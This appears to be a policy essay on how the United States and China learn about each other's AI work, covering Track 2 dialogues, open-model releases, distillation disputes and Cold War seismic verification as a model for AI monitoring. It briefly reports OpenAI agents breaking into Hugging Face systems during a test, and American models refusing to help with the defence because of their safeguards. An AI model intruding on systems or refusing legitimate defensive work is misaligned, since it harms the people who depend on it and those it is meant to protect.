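A defector had already exposed the wider programme. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, went to France to buy laboratory equipment and defected to Britain. He revealed far more than years of scientific exchange had. The American and British governments confronted Gorbachev privately and obtained visits to several sites in 1991, where their hosts concealed as much as they could. Nobody seriously proposed a strike, because the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and neither Western government wanted to weaken Gorbachev.

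### Who was speaking, and who was listening?

Critics of Pugwash have long objected that its Soviet participants worked for their government. The Communist Party chose who could attend and tried to dictate what they argued. *Two Letters to the Pugwash* (2026) examines the letters that Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet physicist and dissident, wrote to the conferences in 1975 and 1982 criticising Soviet science diplomacy. The second letter never reached the meeting he wrote it for.

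China's early participation is an even stronger case. The historian Gordon Barrett found that the Communist Party selected Chinese delegates for political reliability, briefed them before each meeting and questioned them afterwards. He argues that they helped hide China's nuclear ambitions until 1964, when China tested its first bomb and stopped attending. The reviewer John Krige replies in Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues' *Article Review Forum No. 852* (2019) that Barrett has no evidence that the other participants were fooled. He adds that Western delegates were hardly independent either. Jerome Wiesner, for example, was President Kennedy's science adviser and could express the White House's thinking without instructions.

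Defenders also point out that ties to the state could be useful, because a delegate who had to report to Moscow was a good way to get an argument there. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found that after 1989 outside advocates of disarmament could promote their ideas in the Soviet Union more freely but had less success turning them into policy. Under the old system, few people had access to the leader, but a leader who accepted their advice could impose it on everyone else.

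This reply works for ideas but not for facts. An argument about missile defence can be judged by its logic, whoever makes it, but a claim that a laboratory makes only vaccines depends on whether the speaker knows the truth and is free to tell it. State control therefore did little to discredit Pugwash's reasoning about the arms race, but it made Soviet accounts of secret programmes nearly useless without evidence to check them against, such as the spacing of a radar's receivers.

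The other main objection is that influence is hard to trace. The conferences were private, and Evangelista said in 1994 that Soviet archives held less than he had hoped, according to notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. One of his most valuable documents was a 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group. Millionshchikov wrote it to justify further government support, so he had good reason to exaggerate the group's achievements. Abrams (2001), in *The End of the Cold War*, praised Evangelista's book for making a strong case, but he may also have been partial, because he had helped to found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, one of the groups whose influence the book defends.

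Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argued instead that the Cold War ended because the Soviet economy had fallen so far behind that the country's leaders would have had to retreat from the arms race whatever ideas they heard. Economic decline explains why Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, but not why he let Americans put a detector on a nuclear missile. Doing so saved no money, and he could have cut spending in secret.

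Researchers who evaluate Track 2 talks try to get around these problems by assessing each step of the talks' influence separately. In *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a RAND study of the Middle East and South Asia, Dalia Dassa Kaye asks whether participants changed their own views, whether their ideas then spread among experts and the public at home, and whether officials adopted them. She found that such talks seldom led to dramatic changes in policy. By her standard, Pugwash did well at changing participants' views in the 1960s, but the evidence that officials adopted their ideas remains circumstantial.

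Peter Jones, a former Canadian official who has run many such dialogues, argues in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015) that evaluators should judge a dialogue by what it set out to do. A meeting meant to build relationships has not failed just because no treaty follows. This standard is fair to the organisers, but it can make success too easy. The Trade and Economic Council built relationships between executives and officials but made nobody safer.

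Evaluators who care about the risk of attack could look for more specific evidence, such as an intelligence estimate that changed after a visit. Few studies of Cold War contacts do this, partly because the estimates were secret at the time. Most also concentrate on famous cases. Rani chose Pugwash, probably one of the biggest successes, to see how much such talks can achieve at best, so the findings are weak evidence about a typical dialogue.

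Von Hippel and colleagues still encourage younger scientists to build similar networks and advise them to arrange visits and demonstrations, which they say attract far more attention than papers do. They admit that the governments in Beijing, Moscow and Washington have not welcomed ideas from independent scientists, but add that when Gorbachev took power in 1985, few people predicted what he would do.

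## What do American and Chinese researchers and firms tell each other about AI today?

American and Chinese researchers meet regularly to discuss how AI could go wrong, but they tell each other little about what either country's armed forces are doing with it. Documented talks between the leading companies are rarer. Companies learn most about each other by reading papers and testing models. In September 2026, the US government accused six Chinese companies of using such access to copy American technology.

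### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

In July 2019 Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who headed a security research centre at Tsinghua University, about holding talks on AI and national security. The two institutions first met that October. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had held 14 rounds of talks by June 2026. The Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest has supported the talks through his Minderoo Foundation.

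Several participants in the dialogue explained their methods at a public Brookings event, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). For the first few years they published nothing, so people could speak more freely. Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the memos were especially valuable. If a government believes its rival doesn't understand the technology's faults, it may expect the rival to rush out unsafe systems and feel pressure to do the same. The memos showed that the experts on both sides understood the faults, but they did not show whether the two countries' armed forces did.

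The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident, and deliberately left it unclear which country was to blame. Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed which dangers each took most seriously.

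Their best-known product is a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. They needed one because the two governments use some of the same words differently. In 2018, for example, China told a UN meeting that a weapon counts as a lethal autonomous weapon only if, among other things, nobody can stop it once it has started. A drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch would not meet that definition, though many Americans would call it an autonomous weapon.

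Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, recalled that the two sides talked past each other on this subject until they wrote down their definitions. He was speaking before a Track 2 meeting in Thailand in May 2024, which DefenseScoop covered in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. The article does not name the organisers, but the meeting may have been part of the Brookings-Tsinghua series.

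The participants in those talks had worked on a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons and then on standards for testing them. In one exercise, a software error caused a weapon from "Green-Land" or "Blue-Land" to kill a pilot from the other country. The players concluded that nobody would believe the responsible government's claim that the death was an accident unless it had already been open about its safety standards. The Americans therefore wanted to agree in advance on how a country should investigate such an accident, since neither country would let the other's investigators in. A Chinese official once suggested, perhaps as a joke, that 75% safety would be enough, which appalled the Americans.

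The talks are unofficial, but officials hear about them. The American team met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. One participant, a former senior US official, hoped that the Chinese experts did the same. That official also thought that without earlier Track 2 talks, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in 2023. This is plausible, but the official was judging the importance of their own work.

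Other participants make more modest claims for the dialogue. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House official, said that it rests on mutual interest, not trust, and that Track 2 talks can never claim better access than official ones. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, thought the dialogue had built understanding among the experts themselves, but said each new round of sanctions made it harder to continue.

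What the experts learn can also go out of date quickly. At the Brookings event in January 2025, the Americans noted that their Chinese colleagues were more doubtful about AGI. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar, did not believe that existing methods would lead to it, though Xiao said that Chinese scientists disagreed fiercely. An American official worried about a secret Chinese AGI project might have found this reassuring. But Xiao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that by September 2026 the heads of two leading Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek and Z.ai, were discussing AGI in public.

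### The scientists' statements

Four computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The group has met five times, most recently in London in April 2026, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

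At the Beijing meeting in 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. They wanted to prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves on their own, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The next day they presented the idea to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the officials were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

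IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice that September, came closest to asking for transparency between states. The scientists called for governments to register advanced models, disclose information about them and report incidents. They also wanted funds for research into how to check what developers, and eventually other states, say about safety and large training runs.

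In London the group concentrated on attacks by criminals and terrorists. The scientists warned that within a year people with few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before. They urged the United States and China in particular to coordinate their defences and share signs of such attacks. Tsinghua AIR published the full text as *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Such attacks are easier for the two countries to discuss than their own programmes, because neither government has to reveal what its own forces can do.

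Each government can learn from the statements what prominent scientists in the other country fear, but nothing about secret projects. The statements may carry more weight in Beijing than an ordinary petition. Yao is also among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, founded in February 2025, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

### Papers and open models

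Much of what Americans know about Chinese AI comes from Chinese companies' own releases. Many of these companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and test it. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran three DeepSeek models on its own servers, without needing permission from DeepSeek or Beijing, and compared them with American ones.

Outsiders can also use such releases to follow the race. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (China Daily, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after a DeepSeek release in September. These estimates cover only models that companies have chosen to show, and laboratories in either country may have better ones.

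Technical papers can reveal how a company built its model. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 57 days, or 2.8 million chip-hours in total, at a cost of $5.6 million. Many readers took this for the whole cost, although the company noted that it excluded earlier research and experiments. Rivals' analysts therefore learned a good deal about the final training run but little about the research that led to it.

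Papers occasionally also describe military work. In 2024 Reuters found a paper by Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, who had adapted an open model from the American company Meta to answer military questions. The paper showed what the researchers had tried, but not whether the army used the model.

American laboratories have become much less open about how they build models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, the hardware and the amount of computing power used, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some important papers for six months. Chinese companies have reduced their disclosures less, though Alibaba has not released the weights of some of its largest Qwen models. Academics led by a group at Stanford score the main developers on how much they disclose.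 The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the academics also changed the questions and the list of companies.

Rivals can learn something when researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. An analyst could conclude much less from a similar silence in AI today, because companies also stop publishing to protect their profits.

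American researchers can examine the weights of the best published Chinese models, but the weights of the leading American models are secret. OpenAI and Anthropic also do not offer their services in China, so a Chinese official who wants to know what their models can do must rely on the companies' own reports, other people's tests, or access that breaks the companies' rules.

### Contacts between companies

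In July and October 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI. The Financial Times, which revealed the meetings in January 2024, reported that the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. The large Chinese technology companies did not attend.

In October 2026 people from Concordia AI, a safety group based in Beijing, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff on China's approach to AI safety. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, adds that Google DeepMind has joined discussions hosted by Concordia. American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks of AI. Concordia can describe the debate in China,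 but it cannot make promises for DeepSeek or the Chinese government. American and Chinese laboratories may also talk directly in private, since they have little to gain from announcing it.

Some executives have access to both governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Tim Cook of Apple were expected at the state dinner for Xi in September 2026. Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the same group had met in Beijing in May and that licensed chips were still not reaching Chinese buyers.

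Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the clearest example of a go-between. In July 2025 he met Trump, flew to Beijing and announced that Washington would again allow Nvidia to sell its H20 chip in China. Two weeks later Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a "backdoor". Huang can tell each government how the other sees the chip trade, but he sells the chips, so both have reason to discount his advice. He also may not know what either army does with them.

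Companies from both countries have occasionally worked on the same rules. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, an international standards group, published two standards for testing the security of AI systems. Staff from Nvidia and Meta helped to write one, and staff from the Chinese company Ant Group wrote the other. At a summit in Seoul a month later, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, joined OpenAI, Google and others in promising governments that they would publish plans for managing severe risks. American and Chinese academics attended a 2025 conference in Singapore that drew up a shared list of priorities for safety research. The list's successor, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), covers secure facilities for testing models and ways to assess the risk of losing control of them.

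### Measures that companies could take themselves

In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. Sarah Shoker, who then worked on geopolitics at OpenAI, edited the proceedings with Miles Brundage and other colleagues. They reasoned that because private companies build most of the leading models, they would have to carry out many of the measures that governments used in the Cold War. The participants identified six measures for AI, all of which are now in use in some form, but mostly within one country or among allies.

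| Measure | What exists in late 2026 | Between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Companies have security contacts with their own governments | The two governments have promised a channel |
| Sharing information about incidents | American laboratories publish some incidents and exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum | Public reports only, as far as is known |
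| Published descriptions of models and their tests | Common in both countries, with very different levels of detail | Anyone can read them |
| Labels that show AI made a text or picture | Voluntary standards among American companies, compulsory labels in China since 2025 | No common system |
| Joint attempts to make models misbehave, and table-top exercises | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 | War games between experts, not companies |
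| Sharing data and tests | Developers use many of the same public benchmarks | Americans can test open Chinese models themselves |

Four American companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety, and American rivals now use it to warn each other about AI accidents. Meserole, who became its director after helping to start the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, has spent years discussing such accidents with Chinese experts. But a similar arrangement with Chinese companies would be much harder to set up while American officials accuse those companies of theft.

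Company leaders have asked for more. In September 2026 Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke to the UN Security Council (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Altman called for companies and governments to share incident reports quickly. Amodei wanted countries to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify them, along with a worldwide alert system. Altman also said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, but Chinese listeners had no way to check this.

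### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. A company can also use it to copy a competitor's abilities, by sending the competitor's model millions of questions and training on the replies.

On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American companies' AI models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accepts that distillation is a legitimate technique. It alleges that the Chinese companies broke the American companies' terms of use, shared bulk subscriptions among teams of developers, and hid their location by using a grey market of middlemen known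 as "transfer stations". The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

The argument had already intensified after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that shocked Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American ones. Xiao reports that when Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism". The three agencies had not yet published their accusations at that point.

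It is hard to judge from outside how much the Chinese companies gained. The three agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said that it made training a leading model cheaper and significantly faster. If the agencies are right, Chinese progress depends partly on access to American models. That should make American officials less afraid of a sudden secret breakthrough in China, and it would fit the "fast follower" strategy that Mueller described.

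The dispute is cutting off some of the few ways the two sides can learn about each other. American companies can make their models harder to copy by blocking more users and hiding how the models reason, but honest Chinese safety researchers then learn less too. Some in China are also suspicious of American models. A Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. Maxwell reports that officials in Washington were considering in November whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

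In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Hugging Face's head, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that American models had refused to help with the defence because of their safeguards, so his team used an open Chinese one. Xiao identifies it as a model from Z.ai, which the three agencies accused of distillation less than a week after she published her article. She cites the episode as evidence that countries need to cooperate when AI fails. But because the model was open, Hugging Face could use it without asking Z.ai for anything, so the episode involved little cooperation in the ordinary sense.

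### Why people hold back

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) examines what experts can safely discuss with a rival. One danger is that they will help the other side build better AI, even by discussing some safety methods. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it safer but also more useful, including to an army. The other danger is that participants will reveal how advanced their country's AI is. A rival could then look for weak points, or act more boldly because it knew what it faced.

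Guest and Williams recommend subjects that carry little of either risk, such as how companies organise safety testing, how accidents might happen, and how to detect a model behaving abnormally. This is sensible advice for anyone organising such talks, but these subjects leave out how far a rival has got, which is what a government that fears a secret programme wants to know.

Each side also assumes that the other is trying to learn more than it admits. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former American officials recommend safety talks partly because Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese security officials can read that argument too. One American in the Thailand talks assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on the visitors, but did not mind, because the Americans wanted to get their message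 across and a report sent through Chinese intelligence would reach Beijing faster.

Travel between the two countries has become harder. In 2020 the United States barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support the Chinese military. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and that those who went had to report whom they met. Xiao writes that direct contact between researchers is increasingly limited, and that scientists need to be able to talk without fearing that it will restrict their future travel or harm their employers' reputation. She recommends meeting online or in third countries, as the Brookings-Tsinghua group already does.

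Export controls make hardware an awkward subject. In its paper on V3, DeepSeek named only the H800, which Nvidia was allowed to sell to China when the chip first came out. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek also had large numbers of banned H100s, but Nvidia said the company had used lawfully acquired H800s. A Chinese company with smuggled chips could not describe its computing power honestly without admitting to them, so even a truthful account is hard for Americans to believe.

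Companies may also exaggerate their progress to attract investors, or hide it because they fear copying or regulation. Their policy advice can serve their commercial interests too. Roytburg observes that a few rich companies could most easily meet the kind of safety rules that Altman and Amodei propose. Delangue also has an interest in praising open models, because his company's business depends on them.

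### What could the participants know about secret military work?

Some American participants have known military secrets. Shanahan was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation to the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, was the Pentagon's top policy official until 2023. But their knowledge becomes outdated after they leave office, and they are not allowed to share what remains secret. Employees of AI companies know their own models well but not necessarily how an army uses them. The Chinese participants are mostly academics and think-tank researchers, and few outsiders can tell how much any of them knows.

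At the Brookings event in January 2025, a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI differed, and at first nobody answered. Schneider then said that nobody in the dialogue "can speak directly for either side's military". She added that the United States had published policies on the subject, while the participants were still waiting for comparable statements from China. None of the three Chinese speakers answered the question. They might have been franker in private, but they would still have had no published Chinese policy to explain.

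On less sensitive subjects, the Chinese experts do more than repeat an official line. Lu presented his doubts about AGI as a personal view, and Xiao has criticised Washington and also Beijing, for not setting out a clear agenda for the official talks. aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued in a May essay that China should not be "folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone. That is close to the government's position, but the essay also warns both countries against using security as an excuse to restrict scientific exchange.

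Americans are still freer to speak than their Chinese counterparts. They can attack their government's AI policy without permission, and many do. In October, Kyle Chan of Brookings told a Washington audience that a "green light from the top in China" mattered a great deal to serious discussion, according to China Daily. Secret weapons programmes are the exception. An American with a security clearance would risk prison for describing one to a foreigner, as would a Chinese scientist with similar access.

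## Can informal contacts replace monitoring, or do they prepare the way for it?

Informal contacts cannot replace monitoring when a government suspects a particular secret programme, because the people it can talk to usually do not know about the programme or are not free to describe it. Contacts can prepare the way for monitoring, especially when governments ask scientists from rival countries to design it together. Seismologists designed monitoring for the nuclear test ban in this way over 20 years.

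### One suspicious site

Suppose American satellites photograph a new building in western China with enough cooling for about 17,000 advanced chips, which could train a leading model in nine months. An informant says the army will use the model to choose targets. China has said nothing about the site, but it never promised to declare its data centres, so its silence proves little. Chinese intelligence could have the same suspicion about a building in Nevada.

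Within days, satellites could add details such as new power lines or military vehicles at the gate. An American president would probably trust these pictures more than anything a Chinese source said, but they could not show what the chips were computing. Washington would also have to decide whether to show them to Beijing. A government requesting an inspection under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty faces a similar choice, because it may support its case with its own intelligence. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian seismic institute where they worked, expect governments to use mostly public data to avoid revealing how well they can watch others.

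Inspectors could count the chips on their first day. Checking the site's logs might take weeks, and engineers have not finished the tools for rerunning its jobs. Inspectors might find signs of military use in the training data if China let them see it. But no agreement gives either country a right to inspect, so a visit could take months to arrange. Even under the test ban treaty, at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must approve an inspection. Delay matters more for AI than for nuclear tests, because test-ban inspectors can drill for radioactive samples, but the operator of a data centre could copy a model elsewhere and erase the original before anyone arrived.

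A Track 2 group would be even slower if it waited for its next meeting, since the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has met only about once every six months. The Chinese experts might sincerely say they had never heard of the site. The Americans would also reveal to Beijing by asking that someone had noticed the site, which could endanger the informant.

What an executive could learn depends on the company. A chip supplier could search its sales records in a day or two, but the search would miss smuggled chips and Chinese-made ones. The head of a Chinese cloud company would know whether the building belonged to the company, but might break the law by discussing an army contract. So might an American executive whose company worked for the Pentagon.

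| Source | What it could learn | How soon? | Would a suspicious leader believe it? | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Size, power supply, visible military activity | Days | Yes, about the building | The satellites' abilities, if the pictures are shared |
| Inspectors | Number of chips, perhaps the type of work | Days after entry, but entry could take months | Mostly, if they had full access | The site's layout, and military and trade secrets |
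| Track 2 group | What outside experts have heard, and how to interpret it | Days to months | Hardly | The suspicion itself, and perhaps its source |
| Company executive | Sales records, or who owns the site | Days | Records perhaps, assurances hardly | Customers and business plans |

In the numerical example above, a clean inspection lowered suspicion from 30% to 15%, while friendly reassurance lowered it only to 27%. Informal contacts would therefore be more useful for arranging access than for vouching for the site. A well-connected Chinese expert could suggest that officials let foreigners in, as Evgeny Velikhov did for the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1987. But such a visit depends on the host's goodwill, and the host chooses which rooms to open.

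### Which should come first?

People who want contact to come first argue that officials cannot negotiate until they describe the issues in the same way. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) partly blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks on mismatched delegations. The Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to trade. They propose regular exchanges between government specialists on how to test models and reduce their risks, without requiring the two sides to trade concessions. Limits might come later, once there was a minimum of trust. These meetings would be official but would work much like unofficial ones.

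The unofficial talks give this view some support. By early 2024 the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Biden and Xi affirmed almost the same principle that November. The teams had worked out of public view, partly to give their governments the confidence to discuss such matters directly. Their work may have made the leaders' statement easier to reach, though both governments could have arrived at such a basic principle without it.

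The case for putting verification first is that reassurance is easy to give, so a government with something to hide will offer it too, as the Soviet government did after the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. Talks can also replace harder steps, because both governments can point to the next meeting as progress. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants the official dialogue to aim for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. Neither government would have much reason to accept such limits unless it could check that the other was keeping to them.

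The weakness of this position is that somebody has to invent the checks, and each side must be able to confirm for itself that they work. Verification may never be ready if governments refuse to let their experts meet until it is. Governments that negotiate without verification may have to leave out whatever they cannot check. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions for this reason, and the superpowers went on testing underground for almost three decades.

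A more cynical view is that governments allow informal contact mainly to spy on each other or to influence each other's policy. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, came close to saying so to an audience in San Francisco in July 2026. Chow reports her saying that talks were how Americans "get visibility into where China is going" with AI, and warning that without them the United States would lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". An intelligence agency can learn even from a dishonest participant, by comparing what the participant says with other evidence.

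Chu is probably right about why many officials tolerate such talks. But if Beijing believes her, it will send people who know little, and the Americans will learn less. Learning that a Chinese project was struggling might calm a frightened American government, but learning where it was vulnerable might encourage an attack. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that if Washington used safety talks to press China to stop publishing its models, Chinese officials would conclude that the talks were a way of holding their companies back.

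The right order also depends on what the two countries want to build. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told the Straits Times that substance would come "only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thought that a system for warning of AI incidents did not need trust first, as long as both countries accepted that they were vulnerable. Lim and Kok (2026) quote both in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Sun's argument is stronger for emergencies, since a government may most urgently need to hear from a rival when it trusts that rival least. But such a system also depends on someone answering, and US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

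### The Group of Scientific Experts

Scientists from rival countries built the system for monitoring nuclear tests together, so contact and verification were not alternatives. The long effort began badly. In July 1958 experts from eight countries, including both superpowers, met in Geneva and discussed a network of up to 180 seismic stations. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a lecture by an Italian seismologist who later joined the effort, says the network would have identified about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of the rest, because any of them could have been a secret test. Soviet experts expected about 20 such cases a year, and American experts about 100.

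Nobody built that network, but the figures show why seismology mattered to diplomats. Each tremor that scientists could identify from a distance meant one fewer visit by foreign inspectors, and the Soviet Union strongly disliked those visits.

Experts kept meeting occasionally in Geneva until 1973. After the July meeting that year, two young researchers from Sweden's defence research institute, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that such meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a standing group with a clear mandate from governments. Sweden proposed one, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts. The group could design and test a monitoring system but had no power to negotiate a treaty.

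Governments chose the members, most of whom were seismologists. The United States attended the first session, that August. The Soviet Union missed that session but had joined by the fourth, a year later. India and Pakistan both took part, and China had a representative by 1986.

The group presented its basic design in March 1978. More than 50 stations around the world would measure every tremor they detected, including when the waves arrived and how strong they were. International data centres would combine the arrival times from several stations to work out where the tremor had started. If it looked suspicious, they could ask for the full recordings. States would therefore routinely disclose little, and would disclose more only when there was a reason.

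The experts then tested the design three times:

| Test | Stations | What they sent | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 1984 | 75 in 37 countries | Basic measurements | Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| April to June 1991 | 60 in 34 countries | Basic measurements and full recordings | Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington |
| January 1995 to early 2000 | 133 by the end, with 60 countries taking part | Continuous data from the main stations, and recordings on request from the others | Arlington |

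The 1984 test took place at a very tense time in the Cold War, yet analysts in Moscow and Arlington worked on the same data. The test revealed problems with equipment and with differing standards. The Soviet Union and its allies still wanted to move slowly, but in July 1986, the year after Gorbachev took power, the Soviet ambassador suggested exchanging full recordings too. That summer, American seismologists were also setting up their private stations in Kazakhstan. Soviet members of the group began to attend workshops outside Geneva for the first time in years.

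The group published a more ambitious design in 1989 and tested it in 1991. The four data centres took turns merging their results into one list of tremors, and the experts concluded that a single centre would work better. For the third test, the United States paid for that centre, which employed about 50 people and cost an estimated $30 million a year.

Governments began to negotiate the test ban in 1994, and the third test was running during the talks. The negotiators adopted its plan for a data centre and based most of their list of 50 main seismic stations on the ones taking part. They also planned to listen for explosions in the sea and the air and to sample the air for radioactive particles. Countries had shared much less knowledge of these methods than of seismology, so the experts first had to agree on what each method could do. The negotiators considered a satellite system but left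 it out, largely because of the cost.

The United Nations adopted the treaty in September 1996, and early in 2000 the Americans handed over the centre's software to the treaty's new organisation in Vienna. Although the monitoring network was still incomplete, it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Older recordings also suggest that seismology was already very reliable. When NORSAR's recordings were checked after the Cold War against American and Soviet lists of tests, they included every test listed, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo.

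The treaty has still not entered into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and several have not, including the United States and China. Until they do, nobody can demand an inspection. Even then, the Vienna organisation would leave any accusation of cheating to member states, which receive its data and decide for themselves what caused a tremor. A suspicious leader can therefore ask the country's own seismologists, many of whom learned the system by helping to build it. Their judgement may make the evidence more credible than any assurance from a foreign colleague would.

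VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), a paper from a London organisation that studies verification, argues that the group kept the idea of a full test ban alive when there was little political support for one. The paper also calls the group the only continuing multilateral dialogue on disarmament during the Cold War. This is an exaggeration, since governments were also negotiating a ban on chemical weapons in Geneva in the 1980s. By 1992 the Cold War had ended, and Russia, the United States and Britain had all stopped testing. The scientists did not cause this political breakthrough, but their work gave the negotiators a working system to start from.

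The group was also more official than Pugwash. Dahlman, who chaired it from 1983, thought its formal link to the disarmament conference mattered because it encouraged governments to pay for stations and tests as well as send experts. He also concluded that technical work could begin before negotiations, or even without a promise to hold any.

### Could AI experts do the same?

VERTIC held workshops in Vienna and Pretoria in 2017 on whether a similar group could work on dismantling nuclear weapons. The 33 participants included researchers, diplomats and officials. They thought an apolitical group could study verification while governments were not ready to negotiate. But VERTIC warned that the task would be much broader than the seismologists', and that some of the materials and buildings were highly sensitive.

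AI is more like warheads than earthquakes in how hard it is to monitor from abroad. Seismic waves cross borders, so NORSAR could record explosions in Kazakhstan from about 4,000 kilometres away without anyone's permission. A satellite can detect the heat from a training run, but not what is being trained. Seismologists also had plenty of harmless earthquakes to practise on, while AI experts would have to create their own practice events and could not spend 20 years doing so.

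Trials could start at computing centres that hold no secrets. Two American and two Chinese universities could train small public models, exchange summaries of their logs and let the other side rerun a few samples. Occasionally, a team could try to hide an extra computing job to test whether the others noticed. The governments would learn which methods worked and what information each revealed. Chinese and Western researchers have already surveyed the possible methods together (Shih et al., 2026), but no government has publicly given such a group a mandate or promised to use its results.

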